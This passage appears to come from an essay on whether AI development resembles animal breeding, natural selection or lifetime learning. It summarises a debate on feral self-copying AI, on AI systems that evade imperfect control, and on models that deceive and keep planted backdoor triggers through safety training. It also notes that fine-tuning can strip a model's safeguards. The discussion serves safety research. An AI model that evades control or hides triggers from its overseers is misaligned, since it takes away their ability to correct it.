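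They think that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that humans wrote the coding tests that decide which agents have successors, so this is still breeding. The other main exchanges are:

| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry's reply |
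|---|---|
| Farmers select for traits such as fur colour or milk, but developers select for intelligence, which affects whether people can stay in control. | Chess programs far surpass human players and are no harder to control. |
| Anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so there is no central breeder. | Medieval crops and dog breeds also had thousands of separate breeders. Varied preferences make a single selfish type less likely. |
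| Users and platforms may select for virality, evasion of filters or skill in attacks. | Those harms come from human aims, not from blind selection. |
| Language models already deceive and keep hidden triggers through safety training. | Models write deceptive text where the scenario calls for it, and companies train it away. |
| Imperfect control favours AI systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. | This is true of feral AI, but defenders adapt too, as they have with computer viruses. |

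The chess reply is weak because, as Boudry himself wrote with Friederich in an earlier paper, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and companies will have strong incentives to build systems that do. The reply about training deception away also needs qualifying, because the triggers that researchers planted in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training.

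Boudry is more convincing when he separates bad human aims from blind evolution, because the remedies differ. Laws and company policies can restrain people who develop harmful AI, but not a self-copying program. He expects some AI to become feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and agrees that a ban on self-replicating agents is probably justified. He doubts that feral AI would end the world, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

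A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and lick people, so a feral AI might keep the docility its developers selected for. Copying an escaped model would preserve its weights exactly, but a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so its good behaviour could be far less durable than a dog's.

### Learning within one human life

Pope and Byrnes instead separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. Evolution produced the brain's design, its learning rules and its inborn rewards. Each person's brain then adjusts its own connections in response to experience. A training run adjusts one network's weights in a similar way, so they compare it with a lifetime. On this view, the contraception example compares natural selection with an adult's desires and leaves out the learning that produced them. A closer parallel to AI training is the way the rewards a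 child experiences become an adult's values.

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Human learning | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines success | Survival and reproduction | The breeder's choice of parents | Inborn rewards and experience | The developer's data and rewards |
| What changes | A population's genes | A population's genes | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
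| Can the change act on learned concepts? | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, once the network has learned them |
| Can someone choose the criterion? | No | Yes | Only partly | Yes, within what they can measure |

According to the LessWrong essay, human learning is the better match for how gradient descent changes a network, but breeding is the better match for the last row of the table, because nobody can choose a child's inborn rewards. Those rewards sometimes favour cruelty or cheating, while a developer can decide not to reward either.

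The lifetime comparison also avoids Turner's problem of how a genome could refer to a learned concept, since experience changes a brain that already has concepts. But it assumes that brains and networks turn rewards into values in similar ways. Neuroscientists do not know whether the brain does anything equivalent to backpropagation. The essay notes that a few recent rewards don't usually seem to change a person's character as much as emergent misalignment changes a model's.
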